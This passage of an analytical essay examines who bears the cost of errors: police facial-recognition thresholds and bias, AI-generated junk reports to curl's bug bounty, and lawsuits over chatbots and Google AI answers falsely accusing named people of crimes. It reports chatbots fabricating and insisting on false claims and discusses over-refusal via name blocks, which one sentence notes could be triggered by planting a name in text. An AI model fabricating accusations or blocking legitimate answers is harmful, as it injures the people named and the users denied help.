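In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for pictures of women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, had found this when it tested the software for the Home Office. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches with a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The council reversed its decision the following month.

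*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, draws this account from the council's own documents. According to those documents, the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias, but forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of little use.

The forces were describing a loss of coverage. Out of every 1,000 searches, 420 that would have returned a possible match returned none under the higher threshold. Whether that was a bad outcome depends on how many of the 420 would have led to the right person, and neither the council nor the Home Office has published that figure. They could have estimated it by following up a sample of those searches.

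### The price of each step

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports test results in enough detail to calculate the effects of changing the threshold. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and searched for them in a database of about 180,000 photographs. The database included the volunteer in 3,513 searches and left them out in the other 3,914.

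At a threshold of 0.90, the software returned the right person in 91.9% of searches for people in the database, and never returned anyone in searches for people who were not in it. The next table shows how the results change as the threshold falls, for 1,000 searches of each kind.

| Change in threshold | Extra searches that return the right person | Extra searches with a false match | False matches for each extra correct one |
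|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.85 | 55 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 0.85 to 0.80 | 16 | 25 | 1.6 |
| 0.80 to 0.75 | 5 | 104 | 21 |
| 0.75 to 0.70 | 3 | 195 | 65 |

If a correct match earns 1 point, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 is worthwhile as long as the penalty for a false match is below 27.5 points. The next reduction is worthwhile only if the penalty is below 0.64, and the one after that only if it is below 0.05. A force that set the penalty at 19, as in the landlord's case, would stop at 0.85.

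These figures assume that half the people police search for are in the database. If only one in five is, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 produces about 6 more correct matches and 40 more false ones over 2,000 searches. The police would need to know the proportion in their own searches to choose a threshold well.

Police run so many searches that small percentages amount to large numbers. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), from a company that sells face-comparison software, gives a count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, which it attributes to the police inspectorate. If half the searches were for people in the database and the test's error rates applied, using 0.80 instead of 0.85 would have produced about 2,300 more correct matches and 3,600 more searches with a false match.

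The test also casts some doubt on the forces' complaint. A fall in the match rate from 56% to 14% isn't evidence by itself that police lost many useful leads. If their pictures had been as good as the laboratory's, and the temporary threshold no stricter than 0.90, searches would still have found at least 91.9% of the people who were in the database. A match rate of 14% would then mean that no more than about 152 of every 1,000 people searched for were in it. The temporary threshold would have lost at most 12 correct matches per 1,000 searches, and the other 408 or so searches it blocked would have returned only the wrong people. Real pictures are often much worse, and a blurred face can score low against the right person's photograph, so the true loss was probably greater.

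### Who the false matches fall on

The average false-match rate conceals large differences between groups. These are the laboratory's figures for people who were not in the database:

| Threshold | Everyone | White women | Black women | White men | Black men | Asian women | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
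| 0.80 | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% |
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% | 8.4% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% |

At 0.80, a search for a Black woman who isn't in the database returns somebody 9.9% of the time, against 0.1% for a White woman. The often-quoted ratio of almost 100 to 1 is less reliable than the gap, because the test included only 82 White women and their 0.1% rate corresponds to about one search. The figure for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so their true rate on such pictures could plausibly be from 5% to 15%, still far above the rate for White women.

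The laboratory notes that a false match harms someone in the database, not the person in the suspect's picture, though the two most often belong to the same group. It also estimated which groups the people harmed would belong to if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. Black women made up about 1% of those arrests but would make up 9% of the false matches at the top of the list when the threshold was 0.70. For Asian men the figures were 7% and 27%, and for White men 69% and 29%.

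The imbalance between groups is smaller without a threshold. Every search then returns somebody, and White men account for 47% of the top-ranked false matches. A threshold reduces false matches for every group, but more effectively for White men than for the others, so the shares become less equal. Anyone judging a threshold by the ratio between groups could therefore conclude that police should remove it, which would expose far more people in every group to false matches.

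Some of the statistical guarantees use a different threshold for each group, which here would mean sorting suspects by race before searching for them. A shared threshold of 0.85 avoids this and keeps the rate at 1.2% or less for every group in the table, but it produces 16 fewer correct matches per 1,000 than a threshold of 0.80. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes the remaining false matches, but the software then finds 99% of the Asian men in the database and only 83% of the Black men. That gap mainly affects the police and victims of crime, since a missed match doesn't put an innocent person under suspicion.

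### What the test leaves out

The laboratory's pictures were generally sharp and well posed, but police often have only a dark picture or one where the face is partly hidden. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises Guardian coverage, reports that some users submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces.

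The test database was also about a hundredth of the size of the real one, and a larger database is more likely to contain a lookalike. If each photograph had the same independent chance of a false match, a rate of 0.2% with 180,000 photographs would rise to about 19% with 19 million. The real increase is probably smaller, because false matches tend to cluster on particular faces, but we can't tell from the laboratory's figures whether 0.85 is strict enough for the national database.

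The public also doesn't know which threshold police use. The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey. But the Home Office has disclosed that, at the setting police use, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches for people in the database. In the laboratory's table, that figure suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the false-match rate could be 2.7% or more than ten times that.

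The published match rate doesn't settle the question either. According to CaraComp, 74% of the year's searches returned at least one possible match. Based on the test's figures, that rate could result from a threshold of 0.80 if 74% of the people searched for were in the database, or from a threshold of 0.70 if 62% were. In the first case, about 1% of the searches that returned a possible match would have been for someone who wasn't in the database. In the second, 17% would have been.

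### Relying on people to catch the errors

Police forces defended the lower threshold by arguing that officers, rather than software, decide whether to arrest anyone. Under the official procedure, a trained operator compares the faces, then an investigator checks the match and looks for other evidence.

Thorough review would reduce the expected harm from a false match. Suppose a false match counts as a loss of 19 if it gets through review and as no loss if a reviewer rejects it, and that reviewers never reject a correct match. Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 is worthwhile if reviewers reject at least 97% of false matches. Lowering it further, to 0.75, is worthwhile only if they reject about 99.75%. The laboratory didn't test reviewers. Their task is hard because the software picks out the faces most like the suspect's from a very large collection, so every false match they see resembles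 the suspect to some degree.

The review did not stop police from mistakenly arresting Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, in January 2026. They arrested him at home in Southampton for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away, and held him for nearly ten hours. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that the software had matched him with CCTV footage of a man who, Choudhury says, looked about ten years younger and had no beard. Choudhury had never been to Milton Keynes and offered evidence that he had work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary.

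Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". The force denies that the arrest was unlawful and says the investigating officers made their own visual assessment after the software suggested him. If so, the officers repeated the software's error. Checking Choudhury's whereabouts would have been more useful than looking at his face again, because it wouldn't have failed for the same reason.

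Choudhury's photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. Police have now taken a second photograph, which gives future searches another image that could match. He sometimes needs security clearance for work and has to disclose his arrests. In the threshold formula, each false match can raise both the chance of another and the harm it would do. Choudhury is claiming damages for false imprisonment and for breaches of data protection, privacy and equality law, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*.

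Two months before the arrest, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database. That was weak reassurance, because a suspect may never learn that software suggested them. Choudhury found out a week after his release, and only because he had complained. An officer told him there was no need to raise his case for wider learning because the use of the technology was already under review.

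A shorter list of matches could help, in addition to a stricter threshold. Wilding reports that South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom officers wrongly arrested after he came 32nd in a list of possible matches. In the laboratory's test, the right person came first or second in all but one of the 3,513 searches for people in the database. With good pictures, then, police would miss almost no correct matches by looking only at the top few. A shorter list wouldn't protect people when the suspect isn't in the database, because then even the closest match is wrong.

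Police could also vary the threshold with the purpose of the search. They sometimes use the system to identify a missing or dead person, and a false match in those searches is much less likely to get anyone detained. A murder inquiry might justify a lower threshold than a burglary inquiry, provided investigators had time to check each name properly.

### Late scrutiny and a new law

The bodies that might have spoken for people in the database heard about the problem more than a year after the police chiefs did. Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025), speaking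 for the elected officials who oversee police forces, complained that nobody had told the affected communities and attributed the lack of known harm to luck. Choudhury was arrested about a month later.

The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and the inspectors reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny quotes their finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". RFR is retrospective facial recognition, which searches existing images. Officers relied too heavily on matches in a small number of cases, and some didn't make enough other enquiries first. This undermines the argument that review makes a low threshold safe, although the coverage doesn't include figures for how often reviewers let false matches through.

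The government had announced a new law a week before the inspectors reported. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises independent tests for bias and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the watchdog will take over and expand the work of existing overseers. These powers would give the watchdog some authority to act for people in the database.

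A bias test protects people only if it uses the threshold that police will use. The Home Office has bought a replacement for the present software and in 2025 described it as usable "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". The present software also has such a setting, at least for false matches. At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory found no statistically significant differences between groups, so forces could already have used a stricter threshold. The announcement of the law doesn't mention thresholds, which leaves open whether the watchdog will set a minimum or require forces to publish the thresholds they use.

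The replacement has also taken longer than planned. In December 2025 the Home Office expected to begin operational tests early in 2026. It now expects forces to be able to adopt the software from 2027, more than two years after police chiefs learned about the bias.

### Paying for reports of security flaws

At curl, the people who had to deal with the errors could change the rule themselves. Phones, cars and many other products use curl, so a security flaw in it can affect a very large number of people. From 2019 the project paid a bounty to anyone who reported a real flaw. A small team of maintainers had to read each report and check whether the flaw existed.

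Language models made it easy to write a long, technical and convincing report about a flaw that didn't exist. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's reports seemed to be low-quality AI output and only about 5% of all reports had turned out to describe real flaws. He estimated that each report occupied three or four people for at least half an hour each.

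The bounty rewarded guessing, as a test scored by accuracy alone does, because the sender could still profit on average from a report that was probably wrong. Suppose a report has a 5% chance of earning $500, which makes it worth $25 on average. If prompting a chatbot and pasting in its output takes $5 worth of effort, the sender comes out $20 ahead on average. Sending is worthwhile as long as the chance of being right is above 1%.

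The calculation is quite different for the maintainers. If three people spend half an hour each on a report and their time is worth $60 an hour, each report costs them $90. At a 5% success rate, they review 20 reports to find one flaw, which takes $1,800 of their time on top of the $500 reward. That may be a fair price for a serious flaw but is too high for a trivial one. Many of the maintainers were also volunteers with other commitments.

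A charge for false reports would have made senders take account of this cost. If the sender lost $90 for each one, reporting would pay only above a 16% chance of being right:

(90 + 5) ÷ (500 + 90) = 0.16

Such a charge could deter a careful student who has found something odd but doesn't want to risk $90. The project would also have to collect money from strangers around the world and settle their disputes.

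Stenberg announced in January 2026 that the bounty would stop at the end of the month. Ending it is a cruder remedy than a charge, because people who care only about money then have no reason to report even a flaw they are certain is real. The remaining reporters have other motives, such as professional reputation or a wish to make the software safer. The maintainers were in effect betting that these people had already been sending most of the good reports.

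### Why the improvement is hard to attribute

Within a few months, Stenberg was describing more reports than before, with far less junk and many more real flaws among them. The models that people used to find flaws were improving quickly over the same period, so it is unclear how much of the change came from ending the bounty.

Ending the reward or using a better model could each have raised the share of real reports by the same amount. Suppose 5 of every 100 reports are real. If ending the reward prevents 70 of the false ones, 30 reports remain and about 17% are real. If people keep sending 100 reports but use a better model, 17 of them may be real.

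Ending the bounty should have reduced the number of reports, so it can't by itself explain why both the total and the number of real flaws rose. Better models probably explain much of that rise. They were already helping in the autumn of 2025, while the bounty was still running, when one researcher used AI tools to find problems that led to dozens of fixes in curl. Ending the bounty may still have removed many of the worst reports, and the two effects could have reinforced each other.

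The project also changed where people submit reports, and Stenberg publicly threatened to ban and ridicule anyone who wasted the maintainers' time. To isolate the effect of money, a researcher would have to compare curl with similar projects that kept paying during the same months. If junk reports fell as fast in those projects, better models were probably the cause. A large project could also test this itself by paying for reports of flaws in some parts of its software but not in others.

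### Who complained and who was heard

In both cases, one group benefited from doubtful answers while another was harmed by the errors, which makes the harm an externality. The cases differ in which group controlled the rule.

| | Police face searches | curl |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the threshold or reward | The police chiefs' council | The maintainers |
| Who gained from doubtful answers | Police forces | People who sent reports |
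| Who bore the cost of errors | People in the database | The maintainers |
| Who complained | Forces, about too few matches | The maintainers, about too many false reports |
| What happened | The stricter threshold lasted about a month | The reward ended |

The police chiefs had evidence of harm to people in the database, and at first they acted on it. Then forces complained that possible matches had fallen by three quarters. Nobody could respond with the number of innocent people the change had kept off the lists, because those people don't know they were spared and the system doesn't count them.

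Curl's maintainers see every false report they receive, so they could measure the problem and needed nobody's permission to act. But they did not speak for everyone affected. If ending the bounty discourages a skilled researcher from looking for a serious flaw, people who use products containing curl bear the loss, and they had no say in the decision.

Two cases can't establish a general rule, and the police had weightier reasons for wanting answers than someone reporting a bug in the hope of $500. Still, the applicant in the landlord's case is in a position much closer to Choudhury's than to a curl maintainer's. If a developer raises the threshold for accusations, landlords will notice the missing answers within days and can complain about them. So the developer should arrange beforehand to check a sample of the withheld answers against court records, to compare the number of false accusations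 avoided with the number of correct answers lost.

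## Lawsuits and complaints over false statements about named people

Alvi Choudhury could claim damages because he found out that software had picked his photograph. A few people have gone to court or to a regulator after learning that a chatbot or search engine had attributed crimes to them. Their cases show how the harm happens and who bears it, but not how often it happens, because people who never hear about a false answer don't sue, and some who do hear can't afford to. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, learned in 2023 that ChatGPT had described him as a convict in a bribery scandal that he had exposed. According to yam News' *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), which followed five such disputes, Hood gave up his planned lawsuit mainly because of the cost. None of the five had led to an award of damages by mid-November 2026.

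### A false answer that its reader didn't believe

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters, who had no part in the suit, sued OpenAI for defamation.

Only Riehl received the reply, and he doubted it from the start. *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of these cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, lists his reasons: ChatGPT had warned him that it couldn't open the document, he had seen it make things up before, and he had the real complaint to compare. Within about 90 minutes he knew that the accusation was false.

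The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three independent grounds, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the reply as fact. Second, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was careless. He also hadn't shown that it knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that risk, as a public figure must. Third, he admitted that he had lost nothing.

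On those facts h was zero, so the user-only threshold was right for that exchange. But OpenAI had to choose how cautious ChatGPT should be before anyone knew whether the reader would be a sceptical journalist or a landlord in a hurry. If one landlord in five were as sceptical as Riehl and the rest believed what they read, the applicant's average loss would fall from 18 to 14.4, but the all-parties threshold would fall only from 0.95 to 0.94.

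Walters also argued that OpenAI was careless to release a system it knew would make false statements. The court answered that such a rule would make OpenAI liable for any mistake "no matter the care it took", as quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done instead. Such evidence could have included a measured error rate for accusations against private people and the threshold that OpenAI could have used to reduce it.

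In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court reasoned similarly when it dismissed a user's claim. Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* describes how a student asked a chatbot about a university campus, and the chatbot gave wrong information, insisted on it, and promised 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The court held that the promise didn't bind the provider, that liability required fault, and that the provider wasn't at fault because it had issued warnings and taken measures against false output. The student had also shown no actual harm. Warnings are a sensible precaution for a user like the student, who can read them and look elsewhere, but a rental applicant never sees the warning shown to the landlord and depends on the landlord to take it seriously.

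### Readers who did believe it

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, says it has the evidence of loss that Walters lacked. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers told the company they had read on Google that it had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales. No government had ever sued the company. It blames Google's AI Overview, the summary above the search results, and says the pages cited there didn't support the claim.

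The size of the loss is harder to establish. Quinn Emanuel put the documented cancellations at hundreds of thousands of dollars and the damages claimed at $110 million to $210 million. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a letter served with the complaint gave a third figure, $24.7 million for 2024 alone. Some of the gap may come from customers who read the summary and never called, since nobody can count them. But the highest figure is more than a hundred times the lowest, and a difference that large changes the threshold. If the applicant's loss were 1,800 instead of 18, the acceptable chance of error would fall from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 1,800.

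Google tried to move the case to federal court, but in January 2026 a judge sent it back to state court because Google had asked too late. yam News found no ruling on the substance by mid-November.

Robby Starbuck, an American activist, is suing Google over 22 statements from August to October 2025. They include claims that he was convicted of assault, raped a minor, and pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. On 24 July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*). She had to assume that his allegations were true and ask only whether he could possibly win, so her ruling gives little indication of whether he will.

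The opinion doesn't record what anyone asked, and it is unclear who read the answers. Starbuck says two people approached him about things Google's AI had told them. He also says the AI reported giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was relying on the word of a system he accuses of making things up. Adams let the figure stand for now because it could be true. If the evidence shows that only Starbuck read the 22 statements, he will have trouble proving defamation, which requires that someone else received them. His stated losses are mainly distress and fear of attack, and he is asking for $15 million.

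Adams noted in the opinion that Delaware law doesn't require the reader to have believed the statement, so a claim there wouldn't fail just because the reader, like Riehl, was sceptical. She also declined to decide whether Google's warnings protect it until there is evidence of what users saw.

Starbuck had complained publicly in December 2023 and February 2024 and sent letters to Google in July and August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. He needs those complaints because, as a public figure, he must show that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. A private applicant would generally have to show only negligence. According to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, a Google spokesperson said that the suit mostly concerned errors the company had "addressed in 2023" in Bard, an earlier chatbot.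 Claims Journal also described the case as being about Bard, but the opinion treats the Bard statements as background.

Other American cases have ended privately. Starbuck settled an earlier suit against Meta in August 2025 on undisclosed terms and became a consultant to the company. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft after its search engine combined information about him with information about Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. The court sent the dispute to private arbitration in October 2024.

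### German courts treat the answer as Google's own

A search engine that lists other people's pages is usually liable in Germany only after someone points out a clear violation. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), held that this protection doesn't cover Google's AI Overviews. The claimants were two linked publishing companies. When someone typed the parent company's name, Google's autocomplete suggested the German word for "scam", and the overview for that search began with "Yes". It then described subscription traps and unexpected bills for services such as business listings, sent after phone calls that never took place. The overview had mixed in information about other firms, and the first page it cited didn't mention the publishers.

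The court reasoned that the overview contained a newly worded summary and assessment of the sources, along with connections that none of them made. It therefore considered the overview Google's own statement, for which Google was directly liable without proof of fault. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, observes that the theory of liability was unusual, although the falsehood was ordinary.

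Google replied that users could follow the links and knew they should. The court answered that readers' ability to disprove a statement with more research doesn't normally excuse its publisher, just as an accurate article doesn't excuse a newspaper's false headline. It added that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check all its links. A provider that advertises its answers as saving people from reading the sources can hardly defend an error by saying they should have read them.

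The court also considered that if Google weren't liable, the publishers couldn't sue the websites instead, because the websites hadn't made the accusation. Google is appealing, according to Security Management.

A case in Aachen is the closest to the landlord's. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a doctor who was a professor and head of department at a university hospital until June 2026. In late August, a colleague searched for his name with the German word for suspension from work and told him about the result. Google's AI Mode, which answers searches in full paragraphs, had attributed another former professor's history to him. According to *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026), AI Mode wrote that he had harassed his secretary on a business trip, lost his job, received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion and left with a six-figure payment. None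 of this was about him, and the newspaper articles that Google linked didn't name him.

The doctor wrote to Google the same day, but Google declined to act. A lawyer's letter in September had no effect either, and differently worded searches produced similar text. On 24 September the Aachen court banned three versions of the answer. It found that Google could easily have checked by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have detected the error.

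Software can run a simple check of whether the page cited for an accusation contains the name of the person accused. This would have flagged a problem in both German cases before anyone complained, because the name was missing from the first page cited in Munich and from all the linked articles in Aachen. It wouldn't have helped Ashley MacIsaac, since the other man's record presumably appeared under a matching name, but a provider that omits the check would have difficulty arguing that it took reasonable care.

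A Berlin court reached a different result in June 2026, in a trademark dispute over AI answers that pointed users to cheaper imitations of branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that the court didn't treat the answers as Google's own commercial communication, partly because they reflected the search results and included a link for each statement. Trademark and defamation law apply different tests, so both rulings can stand. Together they give providers a reason to keep answers about people close to their sources.

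### The duty to keep personal data accurate

In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the killer of his own children. EU data protection law, which Norway applies, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase false data. noyb asked the authority to fine OpenAI and to make it delete the statement and adjust its model. noyb argued that a disclaimer doesn't make inaccurate data lawful.

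This route is open even if nobody else has seen the false statement. Holmen had asked about himself, so for a defamation claim he would have had to find someone else who had seen the answer. The accuracy duty applies to the data whether or not anyone has acted on them. Holmen also doesn't have to put a figure on his loss. However, the route protects only human beings, which is why the Munich court held that the publishers couldn't rely on it. The applicant for the flat could use it, but Wolf River couldn't, even if it were in Europe.

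Taken literally, a duty of accuracy would allow a system to answer only at 100% confidence, because even answers given at 99% confidence are sometimes false. The reference to reasonable steps makes the duty closer to a requirement to take precautions. A regulator could then ask what OpenAI did to avoid false accusations, and count a confidence threshold with a measured error rate as one of those steps.

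### How each rule changes the provider's threshold

Suppose the provider shares the landlord's gains and losses, and everyone it falsely accuses finds out and sues. The applicant's loss is still 18. The provider's best threshold for accusations depends on how much of that loss the law makes it pay.

| Rule | What the provider pays for a false accusation | Provider's best threshold |
|---|---|---|
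| A disclaimer defeats every claim | Nothing | 0.50 |
| Liability for every false accusation | 18 | 0.95 |
| Liability for fault, if the court accepts 90% confidence as careful | 18 below 90%, nothing above it | 0.90 |
| Liability after notice | Nothing until the person complains, then 18 | 0.50, then 0.95 |

If the provider is liable for every error, it bears h itself and so chooses the all-parties threshold out of self-interest. For this to work, a court only has to estimate the loss correctly, and it doesn't need to know anything about confidence scores. Judging by Wolf River's three figures, estimating the loss will probably be hard.

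Under a disclaimer defence, the applicant still bears h. The defence makes sense where the warning prevented the loss, as it may have for Riehl. But if a court accepted a standard line at the bottom of the screen as a complete defence, the provider could answer at 51% confidence and the landlord could still reject the applicant. According to Eric Goldman's blog, lawsuits of this kind would be pointless if such disclaimers were enough. A narrower defence would require the provider to show that the particular reader had understood the warning and hadn't acted on the statement.

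Under a fault rule, when the provider chooses to answer depends largely on what the court regards as careful. If the standard is 90%, the provider will want to meet it to avoid paying for the remaining errors, but has no reason to exceed it. A standard of 99% would have less effect than it seems, because between 95% and 99% the provider would gain more from answering than it expected to pay. It would therefore answer and accept the occasional judgment against it.

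Courts may base the standard of care on industry practice. In Walters, OpenAI's expert called the company's efforts to reduce errors industry-leading, and Walters didn't contest this. According to Eric Goldman's blog, OpenAI is large enough to set the industry standard, so it will probably always meet that standard, while smaller firms may not. If the leading firms' systems all answer at 70% confidence, a court that looks only at common practice would consider that threshold careful. The Hand formula avoids this problem because it compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents, whatever competitors do.

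Fault rules also fail if few people sue. If only one victim in ten sues, the provider's best threshold drops to 0.74, the same as with a charge for each discovered error, and a 90% standard no longer restrains the provider.

Liability after notice raises the threshold for answering only for people who complain. If a chatbot falsely accuses 100 applicants and five find out and complain, the rule protects those five from later accusations. It doesn't help the other 95, or make up for the flats the five have already lost. MacIsaac and the Aachen doctor learned of the errors because someone told them, but landlords have little reason to tell rejected applicants about an accusation.

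The German rulings are formally stricter than this, but so far they have worked similarly in practice. The Munich court left open whether a duty to check might begin only with a complaint, since the publishers had complained twice. Both courts issued injunctions, which forbid repeating a statement but don't compensate anyone for its first appearance. Once an injunction is in place, the incentive to avoid repeating the claim is very strong. Each breach of the Munich order can cost Google up to €250,000. At that maximum, if an answer is worth €1 to Google, it should repeat the claim only at a confidence above 99.9996%.

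Deciding what counts as the same statement is also difficult. LG Berlin II (2026) found that Google's AI writes each answer afresh, so the same search may produce different text each time. Deleting one text therefore achieves little, and SKW Schwarz notes that the Munich court didn't consider it enough to switch off a particular answer, because the system might generate something similar. A provider who receives a complaint has to stop the system from repeating the accusation in any wording, which means recording that the claim is false of that person and checking new answers against the record.

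### Blocking a person's name

Blocking the name is much simpler. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and it removed the block. Some other names caused the same error. yam News reports that an older version of ChatGPT showed an error when asked about Brian Hood, the mayor who had threatened to sue.

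A block makes the system abstain however confident it is. The threshold formula would recommend a block if the loss from a false statement were infinite, or if the system had no usable confidence about that person. A block stops the false accusation, and a provider can put it in place within hours. To someone who has been falsely called a murderer, stopping the accusation may well matter more than any correct information a chatbot could give about them.

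But a block also removes true answers. The block that stopped ChatGPT from accusing Hood of bribery also stopped it from reporting that he had exposed the bribery. An applicant with a clean record loses a helpful answer, and the landlord may wonder why only this name produces an error. Correcting the answer avoids this. After the publishers in the Munich case complained, searches returned different overviews, with an explicit warning not to confuse the company with a dubious firm mentioned in similar contexts.

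If ten men share a name and one of them complains, a filter that checks only for the name stops the system from answering questions about all ten. It can also interrupt unrelated tasks, such as summarising a contract that one of the other nine has signed. Anyone who wanted to stop a chatbot from summarising a web page or reading it aloud could add a blocked name to the text.

A provider could limit the block to accusations and lift it when the landlord supplies a date of birth that matches a court record. That would protect the person who complained while still letting the system discuss the other nine men's jobs and publications. A complete block is best kept for the first days after a serious complaint, while the provider works out what went wrong.

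### Over-refusal and who pays for the answers

Providers argue that liability would make them refuse far too many requests. Google told the Munich court that liability would rule out AI in search. The court was unconvinced, because Google had offered no evidence and people can use a search engine without an AI summary.

The opposing argument is that without liability, users benefit at the expense of people outside the conversation. Suppose a chatbot accuses 100 applicants at 90% confidence. Landlords gain 90 from the correct answers and lose 10 from the wrong ones, a net gain of 80, while the ten people falsely accused lose 180 between them. If the provider pays nothing, the service looks profitable only because those ten people bear a loss larger than everyone else's gain.

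The applicant also uses chatbots and benefits when other people bear the risk, but this offsets the applicant's own risk only if the answers do more good than harm overall. At 90% confidence the 100 answers cause a net loss of 100, so people who were landlords and applicants equally often would still lose on average. People also don't take both roles equally often, since some have names that make errors about them more likely and others hardly use chatbots.

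Liability can nevertheless cause real over-refusal, because providers don't receive the whole value of an answer. A landlord may save an afternoon at the courthouse and pay nothing for the reply. Suppose the provider receives a tenth of the landlord's gains and losses but pays for all of the applicant's loss:

t = (0.1 + 18) ÷ (0.2 + 18) = 0.995

The provider would then withhold an answer at 97% confidence, although that answer is worth giving even when the applicant's loss is fully counted. This is a better argument against full liability than Google's claim that full liability would end AI search.

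Errors that nobody discovers lower the threshold instead. If the provider receives a tenth of the value of its answers and pays for a tenth of the harm, the two distortions cancel and its best threshold is 0.95 again. Liability makes the provider refuse too often if it pays for a larger share of the harm than it receives of the benefit, and too rarely if it pays for a smaller share. Nobody has measured either share. None of the five disputes that yam News followed led to an award of damages, so the providers' share of the harm looks very small, though settlements and legal fees add to it.

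Providers may have to pay legal fees even when nobody has been hurt. At least six lawyers from three firms defended OpenAI in a case where the claimant admitted that he had lost nothing. If such cases were common, providers would have reason to block names even when their answers did no harm. Requiring claimants to show that a reader believed the statement, or that they suffered some actual loss, would remove most of these cases and do little harm to people like the Aachen doctor. It would be harder on the rejected applicant, who can seldom prove what the landlord read. Requiring providers to keep records of accusations, and to disclose them to the person accused on request, would reduce that difficulty without making anyone liable for a harmless mistake.
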